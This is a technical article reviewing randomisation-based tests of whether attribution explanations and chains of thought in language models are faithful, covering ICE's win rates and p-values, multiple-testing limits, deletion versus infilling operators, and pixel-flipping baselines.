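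Suppose the rationale beats 46 of the 50 random pairs, a win rate of 92 per cent. The other four random pairs do at least as well as the rationale, so the p-value is 5/51, or about 0.098, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. If the random pairs retain 0.45 on average with a standard deviation of 0.25, the effect size is (0.79 − 0.45)/0.25, or about 1.4.

Basu and Chakraborty interpret the effect size with the conventional labels for Cohen's d, in which 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. These labels are generous for a single text. If the random scores follow a bell curve, a rationale with a "large" d of 0.8 beats only about 79 per cent of random sets.

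### The same words with infilling

The second operator, retrieval infill, fills the gaps with words from other texts instead of closing them up. The altered text stays closer to its original length and contains only words that occur in real reviews, but it is seldom grammatical. Basu and Chakraborty also tried replacing words with special tokens that mark an unknown word or padding, but this produced degenerate outputs with the type of language model they tested, which generates text from left to right.

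With infilling, the phrase becomes "gorgeous a seductive an" and the score falls to 0.61. Retention is now 0.11/0.28, or 0.39, half of what it was with deletion, even though the words and the model are the same.

The random pairs are infilled too, so the test result depends on how infilling affects them. If it also halves their retention, the rationale keeps its rank and its p-value. But infilling can also help the random pairs. "A movie" doesn't indicate quality, but the pair will score well if the filler happens to include "brilliant". Suppose that infilled random pairs retain 0.35 on average and the rationale beats only 29 of the 50. The win rate is then 58 per cent and the p-value is 22/51, or 0.43, so the rationale is indistinguishable from chance, even though the same two words would be close to significant with deletion.

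Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that filler from the same kind of text may carry some of the signal that infilling should remove, which would make infilling underestimate faithfulness. Deletion may overestimate it, since a rationale may score well partly because it still makes sense as a fragment. Neither operator gives the true value, and researchers should name the operator when a result holds for only one of them.

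Infilling also adds noise, because a different draw of filler would give the same rationale a different score. Averaging over several draws reduces the noise, but each random set must get the same number of draws as the rationale. If the program averages ten fillings for the rationale but uses only one for each random set, the random scores will vary more than the rationale's score would under the null hypothesis, so the scores will no longer be exchangeable.

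### How far a mean win rate strays by chance

Basu and Chakraborty sort mean win rates into bands with boundaries at 50, 55 and 60 per cent. They call an explanation with a mean below 50 per cent anti-faithful, meaning worse than random, and count 55 per cent or more as positive evidence. The bands are the same for any number of texts, although a mean tends to stray further from 50 per cent by luck when there are fewer texts. The calculations that follow use ICE's formulas and settings but do not come from Basu and Chakraborty.

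If the rationale is no better than random and there are no ties, every number of wins from 0 to M is equally likely, so the win rate on one text has a variance of (M + 2)/(12M). For M = 50, this gives a standard deviation of 29.4 percentage points. The mean over N independent texts has a standard deviation of 29.4/√N points, or 1.3 points for 500 texts. With 500 texts, about 95 per cent of means fall within 2.6 points of 50 per cent.

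| Number of texts | Middle 95% of mean win rates under the null |
|---|---|
| 50 | 41.8% to 58.2% |
| 100 | 44.2% to 55.8% |
| 200 | 45.9% to 54.1% |
| 500 | 47.4% to 52.6% |
| 1,000 | 48.2% to 51.8% |

The bands describe the size of an effect and can't replace a test of whether there is one. For example, a mean of 53 per cent over 500 texts differs significantly from 50 per cent, even though it falls in the band nearest to chance. The bands also count a mean of 55 per cent over 100 texts as positive evidence, when it is within the range expected by chance.

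The 50 comparisons for one text all involve the same rationale, so they are not independent. Treating the 500 × 50 comparisons as 25,000 separate coin tosses would put the 95 per cent range at only 0.6 points either side of 50, which is too narrow by a factor of four. In Phipson and Smyth's derivation, the number of random sets that match or beat the rationale for one text follows a binomial (coin-toss) distribution, whose probability is the share of all possible sets that match or beat it. Under the null hypothesis, this share is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so a rationale can win or lose most of its 50 comparisons by luck.

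For the same reason, drawing more random sets per text hardly improves the mean. The standard deviation for one text is 31.6 points with ten sets and 29.4 with 50, and it would be 28.9 with infinitely many. A researcher with enough compute for 25,000 random scores could therefore use ten sets on each of 2,500 texts instead of 50 on each of 500. This would cut the 95 per cent range from 2.6 to 1.2 points either side of 50, but the p-values for individual texts would be useless because none could fall below 1/11.

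The table also assumes that the texts are independent. Several reviews of the same film, or prompts written from one template, provide less information than the same number of independent texts, so the true range is wider.

Basu and Chakraborty compute the bootstrap interval from 200 resamples and report the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile. Only about five resampled values lie beyond each end, so the ends will move somewhat if the program is run again with different random numbers. This matters little for a win rate of 80 per cent, but it could affect whether an interval that ends near 50 per cent includes that value.

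### Ties

The range in the table centres on 50 per cent only if there are no ties. In the win rate, a random set counts as beaten only when the rationale scores strictly higher, so a tie counts as a loss.

A random set can tie with the rationale because it contains the same words. At Basu and Chakraborty's usual setting of 20 per cent, the rationale for a five-word phrase is a single word. If the program can draw any of the five words, one draw in five will repeat the rationale on average. A rationale chosen at random wins half of the remaining comparisons, so its expected win rate is 40 per cent instead of 50. A method with a mean of 42 per cent on such phrases would look anti-faithful although it did slightly better than chance. The effect shrinks quickly as texts get longer. A two-word rationale from a ten-word text is one of 45 possible sets, and the expected win rate is 48.9 per cent.

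Repeated draws also affect the score for the film phrase. Among 50 draws from its ten pairs of words, "gorgeous" and "seductive" should come up together about five times. The best pair would therefore beat about 45 of the 50 draws, so a score of 46 out of 50 is typical for a perfect rationale.

For the p-value formula to be exact, Hemerik and Goeman require the random alternatives to differ from one another and from the original. For a short text, the simplest way to meet these conditions is to score each possible set of words once. Phipson and Smyth derive an exact p-value for draws that can repeat. It is always somewhat smaller than the p-value from the usual formula, and the difference is largest when there are few distinct sets.

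Different sets can also have tied scores, because a model may give the same output for many fragments or rounding may make nearly equal scores identical. If three quarters of all comparisons were ties, a method no better than random would have a mean win rate of 12.5 per cent. Basu and Chakraborty report a win rate of about 13 per cent for attention when they mask words with special tokens. Ties may explain much of that figure, because the outputs were degenerate.

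Counting each tie as half a win restores the expected win rate to exactly 50 per cent. Ties should still count against the explanation in the p-value.

### The floor under the p-value

With 50 random sets, the p-value for one text can't fall below 1/51, or 0.0196. That is low enough for a single test at the 0.05 level, but the Benjamini-Hochberg correction is much stricter. With 500 texts and a tolerated false discovery rate of 0.10, the k-th smallest p-value must be at most k × 0.10/500, or k/5,000. A p-value of 1/51 meets this condition only if k is at least 99.

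The correction will therefore declare either no text significant or at least 99 of them. Suppose that 80 rationales beat all 50 of their random competitors and the other 420 perform at chance. About eight of the 420 will also beat all 50 by luck, so about 88 texts will have the smallest possible p-value, and the most likely number of discoveries is zero. The 99 need not all have the smallest possible p-value, because 197 texts with p-values of 2/51 or less would also pass. *MMCTest* (2012) describes the procedure as ranking equal p-values in arbitrary order, so a whole group of tied texts passes if its last-ranked member does. Ties are unavoidable here because the 500 p-values can take only 51 possible values.

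If no rationale were better than chance, about ten of the 500 (500/51) would still beat all 50 of their random sets. The threshold is 99 because about a tenth of that many could then be lucky, which is the tolerated share. If only 30 rationales beat all their random sets, most are probably good, but up to a third could be lucky, and more random sets would be needed to find out which.

| Random sets per text | Smallest p-value | Fewest discoveries possible, if there are any | Random scores for 500 texts |
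|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0196 | 99 | 25,000 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 50 | 50,000 |
| 999 | 0.0010 | 5 | 499,500 |
| 4,999 | 0.0002 | 1 | 2,499,500 |

The worked example has a p-value of 5/51, so it would count as a discovery only if at least 491 of the 500 texts had p-values that low or lower.

Fischer, Barry and Ramdas (2024) explain in *Multiple testing with anytime-valid Monte-Carlo p-values* why using a fixed number of draws takes so much computation. The researcher has to plan for the worst case, in which only one of m hypotheses is false and the correction tests it at the overall level divided by m. The total number of draws then grows with the square of m. Even 5,000 draws per text is a bare minimum, because a rationale that one random set in 5,000 can match has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 4,999 draws without being matched. *Adaptive Monte Carlo Multiple Testing via Multi-Armed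 Bandits* (2019) recommends 100 × m draws for each test, or 50,000 draws per text for 500 texts. This keeps the random error of a p-value as small as 1/m to about 10 per cent of its value.

None of this affects the mean win rate, which combines evidence from all 500 texts. Fifty random sets are plenty to show that a method beats chance on a dataset, but too few to show that it did so on one particular text, unless it also succeeds on many other texts.

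### Stopping early

Basu and Chakraborty mention early stopping as a way to run ICE on models with 70 billion or more parameters, though they have not validated it. The method that Fischer and colleagues develop would suit this purpose. The program draws random sets one at a time and counts as a loss each set that scores at least as high as the rationale. The researcher chooses a number h in advance, and the program stops at the h-th loss. At any earlier draw t, with L losses so far, the researcher may stop and report

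p = h / (t + h − L).

This is the p-value that would result if every later draw were a loss until the total reached h. Because this is the worst case, the p-value is valid whenever the researcher stops, even if the decision to stop depends on the results for other texts.

In an example from Fischer and colleagues, h is 10 and the threshold for rejecting a hypothesis is 0.01, so the program can reject it after 990 draws without a loss. If other rejections relax the threshold to 0.05, 190 draws without a loss are enough. The ordinary test with 999 draws planned in advance would still need at least 950 of them before rejection was certain.

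Early stopping saves the most draws with h = 1, when the program stops testing a text after its first loss. A rationale that is no better than chance then needs about nine draws on average, even with a maximum of 4,999. If 499 of 500 rationales perform at chance and one is excellent, the study needs about 9,500 random scores. ICE's fixed design uses 25,000 and cannot detect the excellent rationale, whereas this one can. A fixed design with the same ability needs about 2.5 million. However, setting h = 1 has the same 37 per cent problem as before, because a single unlucky draw ends the test, so a larger h is safer. Fischer and colleagues prove that the Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee still holds with this form of early stopping when the tests are independent or positively dependent in a particular sense.

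### What the random sets should share with the rationale

ICE compares a rationale with random sets of words of the same size. If rationales differ from these sets in some other way that affects the score, a very small p-value may reflect only that difference. More draws and better corrections make the comparison more precise, but they don't remove the difference.

Word position is one such property. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained classifiers on sequences of 20 tokens, such as random strings of full stops and commas, with random labels. The classifiers had nothing to learn and performed at chance. Kamp and colleagues then applied six attribution methods to 1,000 test sequences and recorded which position each method ranked highest. An unbiased method would have picked all 20 positions about equally often.

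The methods clearly favoured some positions over others. On a scale where 0 means an even spread, plain gradients scored between 0.39 and 0.53 on three such datasets with the language model BERT, while integrated gradients scored between 0.11 and 0.23. With a newer model, ModernBERT, plain gradients ranged from 0.05 to 0.66, so the preference depends on the model as well as the method. Kamp and colleagues ran their own randomisation test, in which simulated models picked positions at random. For every combination of model, method and dataset, the methods' picks differed more between training runs than random picking could explain. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness were close to zero for all six methods, so they did not reveal the bias.

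Such a preference can raise or lower an ICE win rate. If reviewers tend to give their verdict in the opening words, a method that always marks those words will beat random sets even though it ignores their meaning. If the opening word is usually "a" or "the", the same method will lose to random sets, as gradients did in some of Basu and Chakraborty's examples.

Matching on position is difficult because each position in a text holds only one word. One solution is to borrow positions from the method's rationales for other texts. For a 20-word review, the researcher collects the rationales for 50 other 20-word reviews and marks the same positions in this one. If the method always marks words 1 and 2, the borrowed sets are identical to the rationale, so it cannot beat them. If it does beat the borrowed sets, its choice must depend on this particular text. However, the model may actually rely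 on early words, in which case a method that finds them is faithful and the position-matched test understates its success. The two baselines measure different things, and a study can report both.

Word class raises the same issue. Kamp and colleagues found that methods also prefer certain tokens regardless of the task. In a second experiment, on sentences about causes and effects, the top-ranked tokens ranged from causal verbs to punctuation. In film reviews, a method that favours adjectives will easily beat random words. Comparing the chosen adjectives with random adjectives removes that advantage, but it also leaves fewer alternatives to draw from. Close matching is therefore practical only in longer texts. The film phrase has three adjectives, which form only three pairs, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/3.

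Contiguity matters mainly with deletion, because a rationale made of neighbouring words leaves a readable phrase while scattered random words usually don't. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, give the example of a negative review whose key phrase is "very little positive". The word "positive" alone suggests a favourable review, and scattered draws from a long review will seldom include all three words. To match on contiguity, the researcher notes the lengths of the runs in the rationale (say, one run of three words and two single words) and places runs of those lengths at random. A rationale that forms one block of 20 words in a 100-word review has only 81 possible placements, so its p-value can't fall below 1/81.

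Tokenisation can also make the random sets differ from the rationale. Language models split rare words into pieces, so a random set of tokens may contain only part of a word. If an attribution method tends to give all the pieces of a word similar scores, its rationale will contain more whole words than the random sets. Drawing whole words at random until the token count matches the rationale's would remove this difference.

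Using random sets of the same size as the rationale is one way to match them on retained information. Huang and Chan examined an earlier pair of metrics that lack this control. These metrics keep each token with a probability equal to its attribution score, rather than keeping a fixed number of top-ranked tokens, so a method that gives high scores to everything keeps more of the text. On long film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while integrated gradients kept 18. Random scores then beat six of seven real methods on the metric that rewards preserving the model's output, apparently because they kept more text.

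Huang and Chan correct this by raising each method's scores to a power, chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of tokens. Suppose one method gives four words the scores 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, which keeps 1.6 words on average. Another gives them 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, which keeps 3. Raising the second set to the power 3.5 gives 0.69, 0.46, 0.29 and 0.17, which also add up to 1.6. After this correction, random scores had the lowest average on the preservation metric with both language models tested. On the companion metric, which removes the important words, random scores still beat three of eight real methods with one model and two of eight with the other.

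The correction equalises the average score but not the shape of the distribution, so a method that gives a few words very high scores still produces a different distribution from evenly spread random scores. Shuffling the method's own scores among the words of the text would match both the average and the shape. This is a permutation test in the strict sense, and for a rationale of fixed length it amounts to drawing random sets of words, as ICE does.

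Even when the rationale and the random sets contain the same amount of text, the tester must still choose how much to keep. On short film reviews with the language model Llama, Huang and Chan found that most methods did better than random scores on the preservation metric only when about 50 to 65 per cent of the tokens were kept. ICE's usual setting keeps 20 per cent. The two procedures remove words differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they are a reason to run ICE at several rationale lengths. Huang and Chan leave open whether the model needs more context before any choice of words can help it, or whether the methods rank the most important words in the wrong order.

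## What ICE found, and how far its numbers can be trusted

Basu and Chakraborty applied ICE to seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They tested attention weights and gradients on four English tasks and on sentiment datasets in French, German, Hindi, Chinese, Turkish and Arabic. The English tasks were judging the sentiment of short film-review texts (SST-2) and full-length reviews (IMDB), naming the topic of news stories (AG News), and deciding whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI). The standard run used 500 texts.

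The table gives the mean win rates of attention rationales in English, first with deletion and then with infilling.

| Model | SST-2 | IMDB | e-SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 / 52.4 | 44.0 / 38.3 | 64.0 / 68.2 | 70.8 / 73.2 |
| LFM2 | 45.4 / 45.5 | 50.3 / 49.4 | 66.6 / 65.5 | 57.0 / 51.1 |
| Llama 3.2 | 53.2 / 52.7 | 71.3 / 91.8 | 86.4 / 42.6 | 56.0 / 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 53.2 / 51.5 | 52.5 / 75.3 | 85.2 / 74.0 | 47.5 / 49.4 |
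| Qwen 2.5 | 68.4 / 59.6 | 94.9 / 96.3 | 77.3 / 77.5 | 62.2 / 59.8 |
| Mistral | 57.5 / 56.1 | 83.8 / 89.8 | 71.1 / 67.5 | 51.7 / 42.7 |
| DeepSeek | 62.2 / 53.9 | 84.6 / 80.5 | 63.7 / 65.5 | 49.4 / 46.7 |

### Deletion and infilling can give opposite verdicts

On e-SNLI, Llama 3.2's attention rationales beat 86.4 per cent of random sets with deletion but only 42.6 per cent with infilling. A researcher would therefore call the same rationales highly faithful after testing only with deletion, or worse than random after testing only with infilling. Qwen's win rate on the same task stays near 77 per cent whether the other words are deleted or infilled, so the evidence for its rationales does not depend on the choice of operator.

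Switching the operator to infilling moves the win rate across ICE's 55 per cent threshold for positive evidence in 5 of the 28 comparisons. Four fall below the threshold, and the fifth, Llama 3.1 on IMDB, rises above it.

The calculations below use the published figures but are not Basu and Chakraborty's. With 500 texts, chance can shift a mean win rate by up to about 2.6 points either way, and the difference between two independent means by up to about 3.6. The operators differ by more than 3.6 points in 13 of the 28 comparisons, so the count of five understates how often the operator matters. That count is also uncertain, because in four of the five cases one of the two win rates is within about 2.6 points of 55 per cent, and another sample of texts could put it on the other side. In the fifth, Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, the two win rates are well clear of 55 per cent, on opposite sides.

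Basu and Chakraborty write that deletion gives win rates 8 to 44 points higher than infilling does on most short-text configurations. In their figures for the three short-text tasks, deletion is higher in 14 of 21 comparisons, but by 8 points or more in only six.

On the long IMDB reviews, some models show the opposite pattern. Infilling raises the win rate by 20.5 points for Llama 3.2 and 22.8 for Llama 3.1, with smaller rises for Mistral and Qwen and falls for the other three. One possible reason is that a single filler word can by chance raise a random set's score in a short phrase but not in a long text. In a 200-word review, the program replaces 160 words, so no single one matters much. Deletion leaves the other 40 words without filler to dilute them, so many random sets may still convey the reviewer's opinion. Basu and Chakraborty did not test this explanation.

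ICE checked whether filler words give away the label. The program excludes a list of revealing words, but 3.7 per cent of 490 infilled texts still contained one. Win rates in those texts differed from the rest by 3 points, which was not statistically significant. The list contained no topic words for AG News, so the check is weakest there.

The operator matters in other languages too. Of the 39 attention comparisons with a valid result for both operators, nine are above 55 per cent with one operator and below it with the other. Llama 3.1 in Arabic falls from 63.4 per cent with deletion to 44.8 with infilling. DeepSeek in German falls from 43.2 to 12.0, but this result may be unreliable because the same model's tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) failed with infilling in Hindi and Chinese.

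### Explanations that do worse than random words

With deletion, 18 of the 56 English combinations of model, task and attribution method have a mean win rate below 50 per cent. Only four of these use attention. The other 14 use gradients, and they make up half of all the gradient results.

Of the 18 results below 50 per cent, four are within sampling noise of 50 and two more are at its edge. The other 12 are clearly below 50, whereas chance alone would produce only one or two such results if all 56 were at chance level. Some attribution methods therefore select words that matter less to the model's predictions than random words. The clearest English example is GPT-2 on e-SNLI, where gradients beat random selection in only 29.5 per cent of comparisons.

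Individual texts suggest how this happens. In the review that contains "gorgeous, witty, seductive", Llama 3.1's gradients ranked "a" highest and ignored the adjectives, and the rationale beat none of the random sets. The same thing happened with "tender, heartfelt drama". These models process text from left to right, so the first word affects how they process every later word. The output may therefore be very sensitive to small changes in an opening "a", even though the word carries no information about the film. Kamp and colleagues found that gradients in other models favour certain positions, which fits this explanation.

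Such examples illustrate the failure but do not show that it is common. A one-word rationale from a five-word phrase will rank last by chance one time in five. Over the whole SST-2 sample, Llama 3.1's gradients won 46.0 per cent of comparisons, which is much closer to chance. Ties lower the expected win rate on short phrases, so they may explain part of that shortfall.

### ICE against ERASER

Basu and Chakraborty compared ICE's verdicts with verdicts based on ERASER's comprehensiveness score in 120 configurations. The two disagreed in 44 per cent of them (53), and in 92 per cent of those disagreements (49) only the ERASER score was positive. Seven models, four English tasks, two attribution methods and two operators give only 112 combinations, so the 120 must include other settings, and the 44 per cent is not a rate for the English results alone.

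In the cases of disagreement, most raw scores were between 0.65 and 0.99. Basu and Chakraborty explain that removing random words damaged the output about as much as removing the words the explanation had selected.

The figure of 49 to 4 also depends on the two thresholds. ICE uses 55 per cent, but DeYoung and colleagues set no score at which an explanation counts as faithful, so anyone comparing verdicts has to choose one. Any cut-off up to 0.65 would pass nearly all the disputed cases, while a much stricter one would fail many of them and could reverse the imbalance. The comparison shows that a high raw score is compatible with chance performance, but it does not give a general error rate for ERASER.

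ICE also compared rationales with the words that people had marked as important on e-SNLI. For three models and both attribution methods, the correlation between a rationale's overlap with the human markings and its faithfulness score lay between −0.018 and 0.033. With 351 to 493 texts per correlation, this rules out correlations stronger than about 0.14. Rationales on such short texts contain only a few words, so overlap is a coarse measure and could miss a weak relationship. The result still supports Jacovi and Goldberg's view that agreement with people cannot substitute for faithfulness.

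### Numbers that do not fit together

The lowest attention win rate with deletion in any language is 15.8 per cent, for GPT-2 in French. In a separate experiment on rationale length, the same model, language and method score 49.0 per cent with rationales of the same length, 20 per cent of tokens. The two results for gradients also conflict, at 14.8 and 49.6 per cent. A difference of 33 points is far too large for sampling noise, so the two runs must have differed in some other way. Until someone finds out how, the French result is poor evidence that GPT-2's explanations are worse than random.

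The wording of the prompt could cause differences of this size. Basu and Chakraborty tried five prompts with GPT-2 on SST-2, and attention's win rate ranged from 43.4 to 72.7 per cent. Only one of the 28 operator gaps in the table is larger than that 29.3-point difference. Attention led gradients by 10.7 points with the standard prompt but trailed by 11.8 with a minimal one. On IMDB, attention scored 60.2 per cent with the standard prompt but 44.0 in the main results. A finding that a model's attention is faithful or unfaithful on some task may therefore hold for only one prompt.

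The scores also depend on rationale length. On German texts, as the rationale grew from 10 to 50 per cent of the tokens, attention's score on GPT-2 rose from 47.2 to 66.6 per cent, while the gradient score fell from 54.5 to 42.0 per cent.

The published confidence intervals are also wider than 500 texts should produce. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, the interval around 86.4 per cent runs from 82.1 to 90.7. Even with the greatest possible variation between texts, where the rationale beats all of the random sets for some texts and none for the rest, 500 texts would give an interval of about 83.4 to 89.4. The published width implies no more than about 240 texts. All five published intervals are too wide, and all five are exactly symmetrical around the mean, which is unusual for bootstrap percentiles when a mean is close to 0 or 100. They may come from smaller samples or a different formula. The main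 operator gap is too large for this to matter, but it matters for results near 50 or 55 per cent.

Basu and Chakraborty also tested four attribution methods on the older model BERT with five datasets and reported the share of texts with a significant result. The share was exactly zero in 17 of the 20 combinations of method and dataset, and 11.4, 33.2 and 57.4 per cent in the other three. Uncorrected tests at the 0.05 level would have flagged about 4 per cent of texts even for random rationales. The lack of shares between 0 and 11 per cent is expected given the minimum p-value, which makes the Benjamini-Hochberg correction find significant results for either a large group of texts or none.

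A result of zero is therefore possible even when some rationales beat chance. The 11.4 per cent result does not quite fit the stated settings. It amounts to 57 of 500 texts, but the minimum with 50 random sets per text is 99, so this experiment may have used more random sets.

The same experiment shows that similar raw scores can mean different things. Attention's sufficiency score, for which higher is better in ICE, was 0.398 on SST-2 and 0.385 on IMDB. None of the SST-2 rationales was significant, but a third of the IMDB ones were.

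### F-Fidelity's alternative

ICE tests the model on strange fragments and assumes that the strangeness affects the random sets equally. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) instead prepares a copy of the model for such inputs by fine-tuning it on inputs with random parts removed, up to a set share of the whole. To test an explanation, it removes a random selection of the explanation's highest-ranked elements, never exceeding that share, and measures the drop in the copy's accuracy. If the limit is 10 per cent and the explanation covers 40 words of a 100-word text, it removes at most 10 of the 40.

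The same fine-tuned copy can be used to test every explanation method, whereas ROAR needs a new network for each one. Zheng and colleagues object that ROAR's network can infer the class from the pattern of removed pixels itself. Random removal during fine-tuning avoids this problem because what is removed does not depend on any explanation.

The F-Fidelity paper tested its metric on explanations whose order of quality was known. It started from an established method and replaced growing shares of the importance scores with noise, usually from none to all. A good metric should rank the noisier versions lower. One test used Grad-CAM, which makes coarse heatmaps from a late layer of a network, on the small photographs of CIFAR-100. When the metrics removed the most important pixels, a perfect ranking would have given a correlation of −1. Plain removal gave 0.81 and ROAR 0.99, so both nearly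 reversed the true order. F-Fidelity gave −0.60, which is far better but still imperfect.

Metrics that simply remove words already ranked text explanations almost perfectly. Zheng and colleagues conclude that language classifiers are robust to missing words and recommend these simpler metrics for many text tasks.

ICE's concern about operators still applies despite this result, because the two experiments test different things. Sorting versions of one explanation by the amount of noise is easier than deciding whether a given model's attention beats random words. A metric can rank the versions correctly on average and still give the wrong result in a case like Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI. The text experiments also used classifiers trained for the task, while ICE's main results come from general language models that answer a prompt.

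The case for F-Fidelity is strongest where models handle damaged inputs badly, as with images. If the model's output on fragments is unreliable, so is the rationale's rank among random sets, and drawing more sets will not help. But ICE tests the model people actually use, while F-Fidelity uses a fine-tuned copy that may rely on different words. ICE also gives each explanation a p-value, whereas F-Fidelity compares explanation methods across a dataset. Researchers could combine them by scoring an explanation and its random alternatives on the fine-tuned copy, though the result would still describe the copy rather than the original model.

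### Removing steps of reasoning

Language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Readers may take this text as an explanation of the answer, so researchers remove sentences from it to see whether the answer changes. ICE's version of this test removes or keeps random subsets of sentences. In a preliminary test on 50 mathematics problems, the share of removals that mattered for DeepSeek-R1-7B was 0.13 when the units were tokens and 0.80 when they were sentences. For Qwen3-0.6B, the share was 0.48 with tokens and 0.08 with sentences. The choice of unit can therefore change the result as much as the choice of operator.

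Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, extended the idea to 16 models, most of them leading commercial systems at the time, on up to six tasks. They removed one sentence of the model's reasoning at a time and counted how often the answer changed, which they call necessity. They also supplied each sentence alone and counted how often the model gave its original answer, which they call sufficiency. On SST-2, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a necessity of 0.1 per cent and a sufficiency of 98.2 per cent. OpenAI's smaller reasoning model, o4-mini, had a necessity of 88.3 per cent and a sufficiency of 1.6 per cent. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most models write decorative reasoning, and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks best predicts whether a model uses the reasoning it writes.

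The study has no random baseline for its necessity and sufficiency scores. It compares them with fixed thresholds, such as 20 per cent for necessity, and adds confidence intervals for sampling error. It also shuffles the sentences and, in three small open models, compares attention to the real and the shuffled reasoning. Neither comparison shows what the scores would be if the sentences contributed nothing.

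Without the baseline, high sufficiency scores and low necessity scores are both hard to interpret. In the SST-2 sufficiency test, the prompt contains the review as well as the single sentence of reasoning. GPT-5.4 could recover its answer from the review alone, so its score of 98.2 per cent is weak evidence that the sentence is sufficient. The necessity prompt also includes the review, so a score near zero may only mean that the model can judge a short review again from scratch, whatever role its reasoning played the first time.

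At the other end, o4-mini's 1.6 per cent is far below chance. With two possible answers, guessing would match the original about half the time, and a capable model that can see the review should do much better. The most likely explanation is that the program could not find a readable answer in many replies and counted these as changed answers. If so, o4-mini's high necessity could also be an artefact.

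A parsing error did produce such a result elsewhere in the study. The first version of the program misread verbose answers on AG News and gave Claude Opus an accuracy of 27 per cent and a necessity of 73. After Basu and Chakraborty corrected the error, its accuracy was 86 per cent and its necessity 3.5.

Three controls would settle most of these doubts: running the same prompt with no reasoning, with a sentence of reasoning from another problem, and with the full chain intact. The last would show how often the answer changes when nothing is removed.

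Basu and Chakraborty argue that redundant lines of reasoning are an implausible explanation for GPT-5.4's low necessity, because it would need at least 1,000 independent lines to reach 0.1 per cent. But under their inequality, necessity is at most one divided by the number of lines, so a necessity of 0.1 per cent implies at most 1,000 lines. Two sentences that each establish the answer are enough to bring necessity to zero, because removing either one leaves the other.

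Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, compare their results with a random order. They kept only mathematics problems that the model usually got wrong without its reasoning, to avoid cases where it could answer from the visible question alone. They then removed sentences one by one, starting with those ranked least important, and undid a removal if the model no longer reliably reached the right answer or if the remaining text became too improbable. A better ranking should leave fewer sentences.

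Removing sentences in random order left between 22 and 33 per cent of them, depending on the model and dataset. Ranking the sentences with another language model that read the text did worse than random in all ten comparisons, by about 10 percentage points on average. Ranking them by how strongly each influenced later sentences inside the network beat random in nine of ten, by about 2.5 points on average. Without the random baseline, the internal ranking would seem to have a 12-point advantage, most of which comes from the other ranking's poor performance. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of ranking, because both ranked methods first discard sentences that seem to have no influence, and the random version does not.

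Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, randomise the order of the sentences instead. They use a language model to map which steps logically support which others. Their unfaithfulness score is the share of the model's dependence on earlier steps that goes beyond this logical support. They then rearrange the steps into other orders consistent with the map and rank the original order's score among the alternatives, from 0 (most faithful) to 1. If the original order were no different from the others, its average rank would be 0.5.

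For a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the average ranks for whole responses were 0.449, 0.361 and 0.521 on three datasets. Liu and colleagues describe these ranks as broadly around the midpoint and see no strong preference for faithful orderings. But the standard errors are at most 0.015, so 0.361 is about nine standard errors below 0.5. When they scored only the final answer, the ranks were 0.616, 0.554 and 0.559, all significantly on the less faithful side of 0.5. The original order therefore differs modestly from the alternatives, in a direction that depends on the dataset and on which part of the response is scored.

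## Pixel flipping: how many random explanations are needed

Attributions for images and tabular data also rank the parts of an input, and researchers often score that ranking by pixel flipping. They remove features one by one, starting with the one the attribution ranks highest, and record the model's output after each step. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, tried this on handwritten digits. They swapped black and white in the highest-ranked pixels first, and the network's score for the correct digit fell quickly as 3s turned into 8s. They also flipped random pixels for comparison.

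When the most important features go first, a fast fall is good, so *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) treats a small area under the output curve as a success. Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025), in *Evaluate with the Inverse*, run the procedure the other way round. They keep the m highest-ranked features, set the rest to zero and average the output over every m:

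q(e) = (1/D) × Σ f(x with only its m highest-ranked features), summed from m = 0 to D,

where e is the explanation, D the number of features and f the model's output for the predicted class. Here a higher score is better, because a good explanation reveals the decisive features early.

Their example attribution gives four features the values 0.1, −0.1, 9.0 and 4.0, so the order is feature 3, 4, 1, 2. Suppose that an empty input gives an output of 0 and that the four features add 0.1, 0, 0.5 and 0.2. Adding the features in ranked order takes the output from 0 to 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8. The score is the mean of these four outputs, 2.8/4, or 0.70.

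### One random order is a noisy reference

Four features have 24 possible orders. In this example, their scores range from 0.30 to 0.70, with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.12. A researcher who subtracts the score of a single random order from 0.70 could get anything from 0 to 0.40.

Averaging K random orders divides the noise in the reference by √K, so six draws reduce it from 0.12 to 0.05. This takes K + 1 evaluations of the metric, one for the explanation and K for the random orders, and each evaluation runs the model once for every value of m. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek and colleagues repeated the random replacement of pixels ten times to reduce noise, and two configurations took about 36 hours on a workstation with 20 processor cores.

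### The inverse explanation

Eiras-Franco and colleagues use the reverse of the explanation's order instead of a random order. The inverse explanation contains the same values, but the most important feature gets the smallest value, the second most important gets the second smallest, and so on.

| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 0.1 | −0.1 | 9.0 | 4.0 |
| Inverse explanation | 4.0 | 9.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

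Changing the sign of every value would also reverse the order, but some metrics use the size of the values as well as their order. The Quality Gap Estimate is then

QGE = q(e) − q(inverse of e).

Comparing an explanation with its inverse takes two evaluations, the same as comparing it with one random order. In the example, the inverse makes the features appear in the order 2, 1, 4, 3, and the output is 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and then 0.8. The inverse scores 0.30, so the gap is 0.40.

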